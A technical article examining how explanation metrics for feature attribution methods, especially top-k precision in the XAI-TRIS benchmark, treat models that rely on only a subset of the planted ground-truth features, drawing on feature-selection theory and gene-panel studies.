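# Missed and falsely included features in explanation metrics, and whether the ground-truth features are the only correct explanation

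## What is an explanation compared with when it is scored?

Feature attribution methods are meant to explain single predictions of machine-learning models. A model takes in features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table, and returns a prediction. An attribution method then scores every feature's importance to that prediction. On an image, the scores form a heatmap, which people use to check whether the model relies on sensible evidence. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list scientific discovery as another hope, since a heatmap might point to genetic factors that nobody had connected with a disease.

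Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order). To decide which method to believe, researchers need something to compare the explanations with. Many benchmarks use a list of features that their makers built to carry information about the right answer. This comparison becomes unreliable when a model gets the right answer from only part of the list.

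### Why a real dataset has no answer key

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with X-rays. A team trains a network to detect cancer, using images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre's images contain many more cancers, and the centre adds a small timestamp in the top-left corner, so the timestamp predicts cancer and the network may learn to rely on it. If it does, a correct heatmap highlights the corner, and a doctor who sees this has good reason to distrust the network. If the network learned to rely on tissue instead, a correct heatmap for the same image highlights the tissue.

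For text, an explanation likewise gives each word a score. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) trains language models to classify sentences by grammatical gender. One sentence, "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat", is labeled "female" because of the words "she" and "her". One would expect an attribution method to score those two words highly and "cat" close to zero, although a model could also get the label right from "she" alone.

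Nobody can write down the correct heatmap for the X-ray in advance, because it depends on what the network learned, which is what the heatmap is meant to show. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on explaining models of graph data, compares collecting the true explanation to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about".

Researchers have substitutes for ground truth, but each has a flaw. A radiologist can outline the tumour, and researchers can check whether the heatmap falls inside the outline. A catalogue of evaluation metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, classes this as a test of plausibility, meaning agreement with what people expect. A heatmap that correctly shows the model relying on a timestamp would score badly on it. Outlining the object in a photograph fails for a similar reason. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate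 and Refine your CAM*, point out that some bird species may appear in a dataset only in front of trees, so a network may classify the bird partly by the trees. Researchers can also remove part of the input and measure how the prediction changes. On natural data, however, they have to fill the gap, and Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, warn that the filling may introduce artefacts or produce an input unlike any the model was trained on.

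### Planting the answer

Benchmark makers avoid this problem by building the data themselves. Because they decide which pixels depend on the label, they know which pixels carry information about it. These pixels are the ground-truth features. They then train a model on the data, run an attribution method on the model, and compare the resulting heatmap with the ground-truth features.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark of this kind that shows both how careful such a design can be and what it leaves open (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence). Every image is 64 by 64 pixels, which makes 4,096 features, and has the label 0 or 1. The signal consists of tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris, here a T and an L. In the simplest case the recipe for an image is

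image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background,

where α sets how strongly the shape stands out. Clark and colleagues slightly blur the shapes' edges and count a pixel as ground truth if the blurred shape covers it. They pose four classification problems.

| Problem | How the label enters the image | Ground-truth pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LIN (linear) | A T near the top left for class 0, an L near the bottom right for class 1, added to the background | Both positions, in every image |
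| MULT (multiplicative) | The same shapes in the same places, multiplied into the background | Both positions, in every image |
| RIGID (translations and rotations) | A thinner T or L at a random place, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees | The shape in that image, wherever it lies |
| XOR (exclusive or) | Both shapes in every image, each either added or subtracted; the class depends on whether their signs match | Both shapes |

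Each problem comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; noise that Clark and colleagues smoothed so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other; and greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. That makes twelve datasets of 40,000 images each, with 90% of the images for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing.

On these data Clark and colleagues trained a linear model (for LIN only), a multi-layer perceptron (a plain neural network), and a convolutional network (the usual type for images). They considered a model to have learned the problem if it classified at least 80% of the test images correctly, and they tried 20 values of α per dataset to find one at which average accuracy reached that level. They then ran sixteen attribution methods on only the test images that all the suitable models had classified correctly.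 These precautions make sense because guessing gives 50% accuracy on two equally common classes, and a heatmap for a model that guesses would reveal little about the attribution method.

A LIN image contains only one shape, but its ground truth in the table includes both positions. Clark and colleagues count both because the absence of a shape at one position is just as informative as the presence of the other shape at the other position. For example, a model could rely on the top-left corner alone and output "class 0" if there is a T in it and "class 1" if there is not. For an image with an L, the model's output then depends on the patch of plain noise where the T would have been, so a correct heatmap highlights that patch. If the ground truth were the L alone, the entire heatmap would count as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues reach the same rule with watermarks that sit on the top edge of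 an image for one class and on the bottom edge for the other. A model can legitimately rely on the missing watermark, so their ground truth is the union of all the regions that any class's watermark could occupy.

The union fairly describes the information available in the data, but it includes more pixels than a model needs. Each LIN shape consists of four blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, or 256 pixels, plus a rim added by the blurring. The ground truth includes both shapes and their rims, while the model that relies on the top-left corner needs only about half of those pixels.

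### Three sets of features

It helps to keep three sets apart. The ground-truth features are the ones that the benchmark's makers built to carry information about the label. The used features are the ones that a particular trained model relies on for its output. The highlighted features are the ones that receive high scores from the attribution method. The makers know the ground-truth features because they planted them, and they can read the highlighted features off the heatmap once they settle how high a score has to be. They do not observe the used features. ("Used" is a slippery word in any case. Haufe and colleagues question the notion, since a model can put weight on a feature merely to cancel out noise in another one.)

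XAI-TRIS compares the highlighted features with the ground-truth features. If a heatmap is meant to describe the model, it should instead be compared with the features the model used. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour. They choose the model's behaviour, even where a model relies on spurious correlations. Wilming and colleagues explicitly base the ground truth in GECOBench on the data-generating process.

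Scoring an explanation against the ground-truth features would be no problem if the model used exactly those features. DFKI says the central assumption of such comparisons is that a model which predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons. Domeniconi and colleagues rely on a version of this assumption. They put six kinds of geometric figure on backgrounds that have the same distribution for every class, find test accuracy of around 99%, and conclude that the networks' decisions rest on the figures. That seems right, since the backgrounds contain no clue to the class, but it does not follow that the networks use the whole figure. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) raise this doubt about shape datasets, noting that a network that recognises squares may rely on the entire square, on its straight lines or only on its corners.

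They also trained a network in which the assumption failed. The ground-truth features in their dataset were objects in the centre of the image and objects at its edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy, but their test showed that it relied on the objects at the edge and ignored those in the centre. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a case from graph neural networks, which work on nodes and links, that closely resembles the LIN problem. A network that must tell graphs with pattern A from graphs with pattern B can output class A by default and switch only when it detects B. Pattern A then plays no part in any prediction, so no faithful attribution method will find it. The assumption has failed in published benchmarks too. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. Its makers had concluded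 that a correct heatmap should show only the background, but a model trained on it was highly accurate when given either the background alone or the animal alone.

Passing the 80% accuracy threshold in XAI-TRIS does not show that a model uses all of the ground truth either. On white noise, the linear model for LIN classifies 89.7% of test images correctly. If the two shape positions are equally informative, which is close to true by design, then with independent noise, dropping one of them shrinks the separation between the classes by a factor of √2. By a rough calculation, the best linear model using only the other half of the ground truth would still reach about 81%, which is enough to pass.

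### Where the score and the model come apart

A false positive is importance given to a feature outside a reference set, and a false negative is little or no importance given to a feature inside it. Wilming and colleagues use the ground-truth features as the reference set, as is natural for a benchmark with planted answers. One can equally use the set of used features, and the same heatmap may then have quite different errors. If a feature belongs to only one of these sets, the importance it receives is correct under one definition and an error under the other.

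| Feature | Heatmap | Verdict against the ground-truth features | Verdict against the used features |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the ground truth, ignored by the model | Leaves it out | False negative | Correct |
| In the ground truth, ignored by the model | Highlights it | Correct | False positive |
| Outside the ground truth, used by the model | Highlights it | False positive | Correct |
| Outside the ground truth, used by the model | Leaves it out | Correct | False negative |

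The model that relies on the top-left corner in LIN illustrates the upper half of the table. Suppose one attribution method highlights only the pixels of the T position. It describes the model perfectly, but every pixel of the L position counts as a false negative against the ground truth. Suppose a second method highlights both positions evenly. It matches the ground truth without error, although half of the pixels it highlights had no influence on the output. A benchmark that penalized every error against the ground truth would rank the second method higher, even though it describes the model less accurately.

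The lower half of the table concerns features that the makers did not plant. On the smoothed backgrounds, a pixel just outside a shape shares some of its noise with the pixels inside, so a model can use it to subtract that noise (statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable). Highlighting this pixel correctly shows that the model depends on it, but lowers the heatmap's score. Clark and colleagues intend this, because they hold that a feature should count as important only if it is associated with the label. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) write in *EXACT*, a later paper on a benchmarking platform, that a model should ideally learn only the ground-truth patterns, but that in practice models also use other features. They base the second claim on the models' explanations, which is slightly awkward because the platform exists to test whether explanations can be trusted.

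In all four rows, the score depends on both how well the attribution method describes the model and how closely the model follows the makers' plan. In their university lecture *Evaluating XAI*, Covert and Lee (2022) warn that a poor result on a ground-truth test may therefore be due to the model rather than the attribution method.

Clark and colleagues note in *XAI-TRIS* that their ground truth comes from the process that generates the data, and that a model might use only a subset of it, "which must be considered equally correct". They concede that two of their metrics do not fully meet this standard. Wilming and colleagues extend the principle to explanations in the text domain, where an explanation that highlights only some of the ground-truth words has to count as no worse than one that highlights them all.

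The principle is easy to accept for a model that ignored the remaining features, but a metric of this kind takes only the heatmap and the ground truth as input, so it can't measure whether the model ignored them. Suppose a heatmap for a LIN image shows the T position and leaves out the L position. The model may have ignored the L position, in which case the method described it faithfully, or it may have relied on both positions, in which case the method missed one. The score is the same either way because the heatmap and the ground truth are the same. Deducting marks for the omission would be unfair to the faithful method, but deducting nothing would give full marks to a method that missed one of the two positions the model used.

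## Why can a model rely on only some of the ground-truth features?

A model can ignore some ground-truth features when the features it uses carry the same information. Such repetition is common in ordinary datasets. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a temperature that appears in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) describes a less obvious case. A colour with four possible values usually enters a neural network as four yes-or-no columns, and any one of them can be worked out from the other three.

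### When nothing is lost

Let F be the full set of features, Y the label and S the features that a model uses. Ignoring the rest costs nothing if

Y ⊥ (F \ S) | S,

which means that, given S, the label is independent of all the other features. Someone who knows the values in S can then learn nothing more about the label from the rest, and S is a sufficient set. *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection* expresses the condition through mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is sufficient if I(Y; S) = I(Y; F).

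Two features can also overlap partially. Sengupta and colleagues model this as

x₂ = αx₁ + √(1 − α²) Z,

where Z is independent noise and α runs from 0 (unrelated features) towards 1 (copies). If the label depends only on x₁, then x₁ is sufficient on its own whatever the value of α, while x₂ becomes sufficient only in the limit where it is a copy.

Removing one feature at a time is misleading when two features are exact copies. In *MCIR* (2026), Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues score a feature by how much information it adds about a model's output beyond a few closely related features. Neither copy adds anything beyond the other, so both score zero, even if together they carry all the information the model needs.

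Sufficiency is a stricter condition than equal accuracy. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of having a disease given the features in S, and one more test would change that chance to 60% or 80%. The best guess is "disease" either way, so leaving out the test doesn't change the accuracy, even though the test is informative. A benchmark that checks only accuracy can't show whether a model has all the available information.

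### Relevance and Markov boundaries

Researchers in feature selection, who look for small sets of inputs that predict well, encountered this problem long before there were benchmarks for heatmaps. Kohavi and John define a feature's relevance by its effect on the best possible classifier. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes that classifier worse. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adding it to some smaller set of features improves the best classifier for that set. All other features are irrelevant.

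They illustrate this with five yes-or-no features, in which X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ the opposite of X₃. The label is 1 if exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. X₁ is strongly relevant because nothing can replace it. X₂ and X₄ are only weakly relevant because each can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. A perfect classifier can therefore use {X₁, X₂} or {X₁, X₄} equally well.

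Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021) point out in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* that the word "weakly" is misleading here. If every useful feature has a copy in the dataset, all the useful features are only weakly relevant, and a model that dropped them would have no useful features left. They therefore call a feature indispensable if it belongs to every best set, replaceable if it belongs to some but not all, and redundant if it carries information but belongs to none.

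A Markov boundary (some papers call it a "Markov blanket") is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if anything is removed. {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄} are both Markov boundaries. There can be several boundaries even when no feature is an exact copy of another. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) gives an example in which genes A and B do not determine each other but carry the same information about a disease, so {A, C} and {B, C} predict it equally well. More data would not settle the choice between them. Statnikov and Aliferis also generated artificial datasets that closely imitated real gene measurements. In those with 4,500 to 30,000 samples, their algorithm found between 160 and 644 gene sets that predicted as well as any. Between 53 and 279 of these contained no smaller set that the algorithm had found.

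*Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) states that there is a single Markov boundary exactly when the features common to all boundaries form a boundary themselves. In Kohavi and John's example, the only common feature is X₁, which predicts nothing alone, so there is more than one boundary. Noise often makes the boundary unique. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), if the distribution is strictly positive, meaning roughly that every combination of feature values is possible, the boundary is unique and consists of the strongly relevant features.

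### The tetrominoes, with and without noise

In LIN, detecting either the T or the L is enough to determine the class if the background is blank. Even a single pixel from either position is enough, because it is lit for one class and dark for the other. Each shape has at least 256 pixels, so LIN without noise has at least 512 Markov boundaries of one pixel each, and no pixel is strongly relevant.

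A model has less choice of features in the XOR problem. The class depends on whether the two shapes have matching signs, so a model that uses only one shape can do no better than guess. An accurate model needs at least one pixel from each shape, which still leaves more than 65,000 possible pairs when there is no noise. A heatmap that omits an entire shape may therefore be faithful in LIN, but for an accurate model in XOR it must be missing pixels that the model uses.

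With white noise, strictly speaking, no proper subset of the ground-truth features is sufficient. Each pixel of the two shapes is now a slightly unreliable indicator of the class, and using more of them helps average out the noise. The best classifier for LIN therefore gives some weight to every pixel of both shapes and none to the others, so the only Markov boundary is the entire ground truth.

The loss from using a subset can nevertheless be small. Take a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features

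x₁ = y + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = y + 0.5ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard Gaussian noise. The best model that uses x₁ alone predicts the sign of x₁. It is right whenever the noise does not push x₁ across zero, which happens with probability Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2), or about 97.7% (Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution). The best model with both features predicts the sign of their average. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, and raises the accuracy to Φ(2.83), or about 99.8%. In general, n such features with noise σ give an accuracy of Φ(√n/σ).

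Whether this difference matters depends on the purpose. The one-feature model makes about 228 mistakes per 10,000 cases and the two-feature model makes about 23, which is a strong reason to use both features if the error rate matters. Either model would pass a benchmark that requires only 80% accuracy. The one-feature model would keep passing until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 1.19, at which point the two-feature model would be 88% accurate.

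On the white-noise background in XAI-TRIS, a linear model that used only one LIN shape would just pass the threshold, as estimated earlier. On the smoothed backgrounds, Clark and colleagues report 100.0% accuracy for the linear model. If each shape with its surroundings again carries half of the evidence, a model that relied on only one of them would still be right about 99% of the time. It would then be hard to tell from accuracy that the model had ignored the other shape.

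### How training settles on a subset

If several sets of features predict about equally well, the training procedure determines which set a model uses. For example, the output of a linear model with two identical features depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, so the data cannot determine how the model divides that sum between them.

A penalty on large weights may determine how the model divides weight between two copies of a feature. The common L2 penalty, w₁² + w₂², is lowest when the two weights are equal, so it leads the model to use both copies. The L1 penalty, |w₁| + |w₂|, is a sparsity penalty, which tends to push many weights to exactly zero. For identical copies, it is the same for every division into non-negative weights, so it favors none of them. But if one copy has slightly larger values than the other, a smaller weight on it has the same effect, and the L1 penalty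 is lowest when the model ignores the other copy, even though that copy is just as informative.

Without a penalty, the random starting weights affect how much the model relies on each feature. Each training step changes the weights of two identical features by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains. Stopping early can also favour a subset of features when some have stronger signals. The weights on the stronger features grow fastest, and all the updates shrink as errors become rare. If training ends then, the weaker features keep small weights. Clark and colleagues trained without a penalty for 500 passes through the data, but kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on the validation images, which is a mild form of early stopping.

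The type of model limits the choice further. Kohavi and John consider a label that is 1 if X₁ and X₂ are both 1, or if X₃ is 1. All three features are strongly relevant. But a model that can only combine conditions on single features with "and", not "or", does best by using X₃ alone, which is right in seven of the eight equally likely cases (87.5%). Adding either of the other features makes it less accurate. Neural networks are far more flexible, but their architecture still matters. In XAI-TRIS, explanations of different architectures highlighted different pixels within the ground truth, although all the models had passed the accuracy threshold. Clark and colleagues also saw differences in the false positives, so the attribution methods may account for some of the disagreement.

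### The gene panels

The most detailed evidence on trained models comes from *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026). Biologists often train a model to recognise a disease from gene activity, then report the genes most important to the model as a finding. Bensmail asked whether equally accurate models would yield the same genes.

The main experiment used 9,186 tumour samples and 727 normal tissue samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, with the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 different ways. For each split, Bensmail trained 100 logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers, varying only the strength of the L2 penalty. The 10,000 models had an average test accuracy of 98.4%. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points on average,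 and their predictions agreed about 99% of the time.

Their explanations differed much more. Bensmail computed them with SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, and compared the 50 highest-ranked genes. LIME placed the gene HMGCS2 in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly penalised models, and in none for weakly penalised ones. It placed CCK there in 2 divisions for strongly penalised models and 87 for weakly penalised ones. The average explanations at the two ends of the penalty range shared about 34 of their top 50 genes. SHAP is deterministic for these models, but its rankings also changed with the penalty, so the attribution method cannot be the whole cause.

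Because 93% of the samples are tumours, a model that always predicted "tumour" would be right 93% of the time. The 0.21-point difference in accuracy should therefore be compared with the remaining 7 points, not the full 100. The strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions. Bensmail treats differences below one point as negligible, which is a convention in this field, but the two groups are not exactly equal in accuracy.

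Researchers commonly average explanations over many settings, which Bensmail also simulated. By LIME, an averaged list of 50 genes shared 41 with its closest single model. The range of penalties the simulated researcher chose to search mostly determined which model was closest (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 averaged lists from a conventional range. Of those lists, 43 also combined genes typical of both ends more fully than any of the models averaged.

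Bensmail then rebuilt a published workflow that predicts resistance to radiation from the activity of 22,835 genes in 915 tumours, and trained it on 20 resamples of the patients. Two of the resulting models typically shared about nine of their top 50 genes. To check whether this came from explaining different patients, Bensmail compared the overlap between top-50 lists, which is the number of shared genes divided by the number of distinct genes across both lists. The overlap was 0.89 when one model was explained on two separate groups of 40 patients and 0.11 when two models were explained on the same 40 patients, so the disagreement came from differences between the models.

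None of this proves that redundant genes are the cause, so Bensmail also ran a control experiment on synthetic data. The data had eighteen noise features and two interchangeable copies of one signal. A clustering procedure sorted the explanations from 50 training runs into five groups.

| Runs in the group | Share of importance on copy 1 | Share on copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
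| 5 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

No group had measurable importance on the noise features. In a companion experiment with two independent features that the model needed together, the explanations formed a single group, so redundancy alone was enough to produce very different explanations. Of the 50 runs with the duplicated feature, 27 fell into groups with nearly all the importance on one copy. A benchmark that treated both copies as ground truth would count a missed feature in each of those 27 explanations, although the other copy added no information.

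Bensmail calls the control an illustration, since it used a single synthetic dataset. The five groups are also somewhat arbitrary, because the procedure cut a continuous range of possible divisions into pieces. The copies were interchangeable, whereas two planted shapes on a noisy background each add some information. The experiment shows that trained models can differ in this way, but it doesn't estimate how often they do in benchmarks such as XAI-TRIS.

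The gene data are harder to interpret. When Bensmail compressed the 1,000 genes into 50 or 100 uncorrelated components, the explanations became nearly identical, as one would expect if correlated genes had caused the earlier differences. But compression discards information, and the resulting explanations describe components instead of genes. A model with an L2 penalty keeps all 1,000 genes, so a gene that leaves the top 50 has lost weight relative to others but is still in the model. Bensmail did not test sparsity penalties, which would remove genes entirely. Changing the random seed does not always matter either, since gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, gave nearly the same explanation from every seed.

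### Subsets and shortcuts

Whether a feature is sufficient depends on the dataset, so a feature that is sufficient in the training data may be useless elsewhere. Kohavi and John describe an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of features that determines the label in the training data. Given medical records that include social security numbers, it would select only that number, because each patient has a different one. The number determines every diagnosis in the training data but doesn't help diagnose a new patient.

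An ordinary test on held-out patients would expose that mistake, but it would not expose the X-ray network's reliance on a hospital's timestamp if the test images came from the same two hospitals, because the timestamp predicts cancer there too. Finding such a shortcut requires testing the model on data from elsewhere.

Bensmail's data suggest how this could happen with genes. Bensmail checked whether each gene was more or less active in tumours than in normal tissue at each of 30 sites that had supplied both. Five of the twelve genes most typical of the weakly penalised models were clearly more active in tumours at six or more sites and clearly less active at six or more others. Only one of the twelve genes typical of the strongly penalised models was this inconsistent. A model that relied heavily on one of the inconsistent genes might do well on the pooled data and badly at a new hospital,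 although Bensmail did not test this.

Models that rely on a subset can also predict well on new data. Statnikov and Aliferis tested gene sets that their algorithm had found in one dataset on patient data from a different laboratory or measuring platform. In five of six tests, the sets predicted as well as those from any method they tried, and in the sixth they fell short by less than 0.009 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many different subsets were therefore legitimate for prediction, but they were not all equally good for finding causes. In the example with genes A, B and C, A helps to cause the disease while B is only associated with it, so a researcher who saw only {B, C} might study the wrong gene.

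In a synthetic benchmark, all the planted features are legitimate as long as new images are generated the same way. But a model that relies on fewer of them can be more fragile if the generation process changes. Suppose that x₁ in the example with two noisy features becomes pure noise. The accuracy of the model that uses only x₁ drops from 97.7% to 50%, while the model that averages both features still gets about 92% right. An explanation that highlighted x₂ for the one-feature model because x₂ belongs to the ground truth would make that model look more robust than it is.

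## How does precision treat a missed feature?

Clark and colleagues first designed XAI-TRIS with 8 by 8 pixel images and unblurred tetrominoes one pixel thick. In the LIN problem at that size, the T and the L cover four pixels each, so 8 of the 64 pixels are ground truth. Suppose an explanation divides importance equally among the four pixels of the T and gives zero to the other 60. This explanation misses half of the ground-truth features and falsely includes none. Its precision is either 1 or about 0.53, depending on which kind of precision the benchmark uses.

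### Ordinary precision and recall

Precision and recall need a yes-or-no answer for every pixel, so the first step is to decide which pixels count as selected. If H is the set of selected pixels and G is the ground truth, then

precision = |H ∩ G| / |H| and recall = |H ∩ G| / |G|,

where the bars mean the number of pixels in a set. Precision is the share of the selected pixels that belong to the ground truth, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of the ground truth that the explanation selects, so false negatives lower it. (In this section, both kinds of error are relative to the ground-truth features.)

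If every pixel with importance above zero counts as selected, the T-only explanation has a precision of 4/4 = 1 and a recall of 4/8 = 0.5. The four missing pixels do not appear in the formula for precision. Ordinary precision is therefore subset invariant, but a perfect score is also very easy to get, since an explanation that highlighted only one pixel of the T would also score 1.

The result also depends on the selection threshold. *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.basic*, from the graph neural network library PyTorch Geometric, sets a default threshold of 0.5 for precision and recall. If the importance scores in the example add up to 1, each pixel of the T gets 0.25, so no pixel passes the threshold and precision becomes 0/0. If the scores are rescaled so that the highest is 1, all four pixels pass and precision is 1 again.

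### Why top-k precision equals recall

A benchmark with planted features doesn't need a threshold, because its makers know how many features they planted. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues select the k pixels with the highest absolute importance, where k is the number of ground-truth pixels. The score is the share of those k pixels that are in the ground truth.

This choice makes H and G the same size. If t of the selected pixels are correct, the other k − t are false positives. The ground truth also has k pixels, of which the explanation found t, so there are k − t false negatives as well. Hence

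precision = t/k = recall.

When a ground-truth pixel drops out of the top k, a pixel from outside the ground truth takes its place, so a missed feature always comes with a falsely included one, and vice versa.

The table compares five explanations of the 64-pixel image. Each spreads its importance evenly over the pixels listed. When pixels tie for the last places in the top eight, the figure is the average over random draws.

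| Highlighted pixels | Ordinary precision | Recall | Top-8 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight ground-truth pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The T only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| The T and four background pixels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All eight and eight background pixels | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One pixel of the T | 1 | 0.125 | 0.22 |

The second, third and fourth explanations have nearly the same top-8 precision, despite having quite different faults. An explanation that puts half of its importance on the background scores almost as well as one that puts none there. The T-only explanation is exactly right for a model that uses only the T position, but it still falls short of the maximum score by almost half.

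### The same measure under another name

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls this measure relevance rank accuracy. Its benchmark pairs computer-generated scenes of several coloured objects with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For simple questions, the ground truth is the set of pixels that show the object the question is about. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scored pixels that lie on that object, where K is the number of pixels in the set.

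Arras and colleagues present the measure as an improvement on intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels that two sets share by the number that belong to at least one of them. They object that intersection over union favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, although a network may rely on only part of it, and they write that their own metrics do not have this limitation. For relevance rank accuracy, this is not correct. If the score is r, the top K pixels and the object share rK pixels and together cover 2K − rK, so their intersection over union is

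r / (2 − r).

This rises whenever r rises, so the two measures rank explanations of any single image in the same order, and both reach 1 only if the top K pixels cover the entire object. Relevance rank accuracy has the advantage of not requiring a threshold, but it is no more tolerant of omissions.

The measure is still in use. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing explanations of time series, includes it under Arras and colleagues' name. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests attribution methods on tabular data, reports top-k precision together with the share of importance that falls on noise features. The noise share helps because it distinguishes the T-only explanation, which puts no importance on noise, from the one that also highlights four background pixels, which puts half its importance there.

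### Who gets the remaining places?

The figure of 0.53 for the T-only explanation depends on how a program handles ties. The T fills four of the eight places, and 60 pixels with zero importance tie for the other four. Four of these 60 belong to the L. If the program draws at random, it finds on average 4 × 4/60 ≈ 0.27 of them, so the expected score is (4 + 0.27)/8 ≈ 0.53. In general, if an explanation highlights s of the k ground-truth pixels in an image of n pixels and nothing else, its expected score is

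[s + (k − s)² / (n − s)] / k.

The full-size LIN images give the same result if one ignores the blurred rims, because the two shapes again cover an eighth of the image.

About three-quarters of random draws contain no pixel of the L and score exactly 0.5. Other rules give very different scores for the same explanation.

| Treatment of the 60 tied pixels | Score |
|---|---|
| Draw four at random | 0.53 on average |
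| Take four that happen to be the L | 1 |
| Take four from the background | 0.5 |
| Leave the places empty and divide by 8 | 0.5 |
| Leave the places empty and divide by the 4 pixels selected | 1 |
| Admit all 60 and divide by 64 | 0.125 |

The fifth row is ordinary precision, so a small change in a program can turn one metric into the other.

Published definitions tend to leave the tie-breaking rule open. Arras and colleagues' formula lists the selected pixels in strictly decreasing order of importance, which assumes that there are no ties. The evaluation code that Leila Arras published sorts all the pixels, reverses the list and takes the first K, so the order in which the sorting routine leaves tied pixels decides which of them count. If the routine keeps them in their original order, the reversal puts the tied pixels at the end of the bottom row first. If two pixels of the L lie there,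 the T-only explanation scores 6/8 = 0.75. An explanation that highlights only the L scores 0.5, because the T is at the top of the image, even though this explanation also finds one shape and misses the other.

Different metrics in one package can also treat ties differently. According to xaitimesynth's *Metrics* page, its function for relevance rank accuracy uses a sorting routine to order tied features, whereas its function for the precision-recall curve includes all tied features at once. This curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and the area under it for the T-only explanation is 0.78.

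The problem remains with the many attribution methods that rarely produce exact zeros. If the 60 pixels have tiny, random scores instead, the four highest-scoring ones take the last four places, and the expected result is again 0.53. A pixel can take a place in the top eight with a millionth of the total importance or with a quarter of it.

### Did the design play down omissions?

Clark and colleagues write in *XAI-TRIS* that precision and the earth mover's distance (how much of an explanation's importance must move, and how far, to match the ground truth) are both "designed to de-emphasize the impact of false-negative omissions" and to emphasize false positives, though neither is fully neutral towards subsets of the ground-truth features. They repeat this in *EXACT*, where they also define precision by the top k features.

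For top-k precision, the claim conflicts with the identity above. Each omission adds exactly one false positive and lowers precision by 1/k, so the metric can't weight one error more than the other. Later in *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues write that the earth mover's distance does not penalize false negatives "as harshly as Precision and other 'top-k' metrics do". Strictly speaking, the two remarks are compatible, since the first compares two kinds of error and the second compares two metrics. But a reader of the first would wrongly expect precision to penalize a subset explanation only lightly. The mistaken claim has a limited effect on their findings, because they moved the precision results to the appendix and based the main text on the other two metrics.

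The claim fits an older metric better. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) also argues that a model may use only some of the informative features, so false negatives should be penalized much less than false positives. Its metric lowers the threshold as far as possible while at least 90% of the pixels outside the ground truth stay below it, then computes ordinary precision on the pixels that pass, so the number of selected pixels isn't fixed. In the running example, at most 5 of the 56 background pixels can pass. A threshold of zero would admit all 56, so the threshold has to stay above zero. Only the T then passes, and the T-only explanation scores 1.

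Even this metric forgives omissions completely only when the remaining pixels tie. If they have tiny, unequal scores, the threshold falls until exactly five background pixels have passed, and the score becomes

t / (t + 5),

where t is the number of ground-truth pixels above the threshold. An explanation with all eight at the top then scores 8/13, or about 0.62, and the T-only explanation averages about 0.47. The omission costs about a quarter of the score, compared with almost half under top-k precision. Wilming and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that ground-truth features with low scores do not influence the metric, but it does play down omissions. Clark and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, kept the reasoning and changed the metric, which may be how the claim came to be attached to top-k precision.

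There are two other ways to defend the claim. One is that top-k precision depends only on how the pixels rank by importance. If the T pixels had an importance of 0.24 each, the L pixels 0.01 each and the background zero, precision would be 1, so the metric doesn't penalize an explanation for underrating a feature without missing it entirely. But it doesn't penalize weak false positives either. If the 56 background pixels had 0.005 each, together more than a fifth of all the importance, precision would still be 1.

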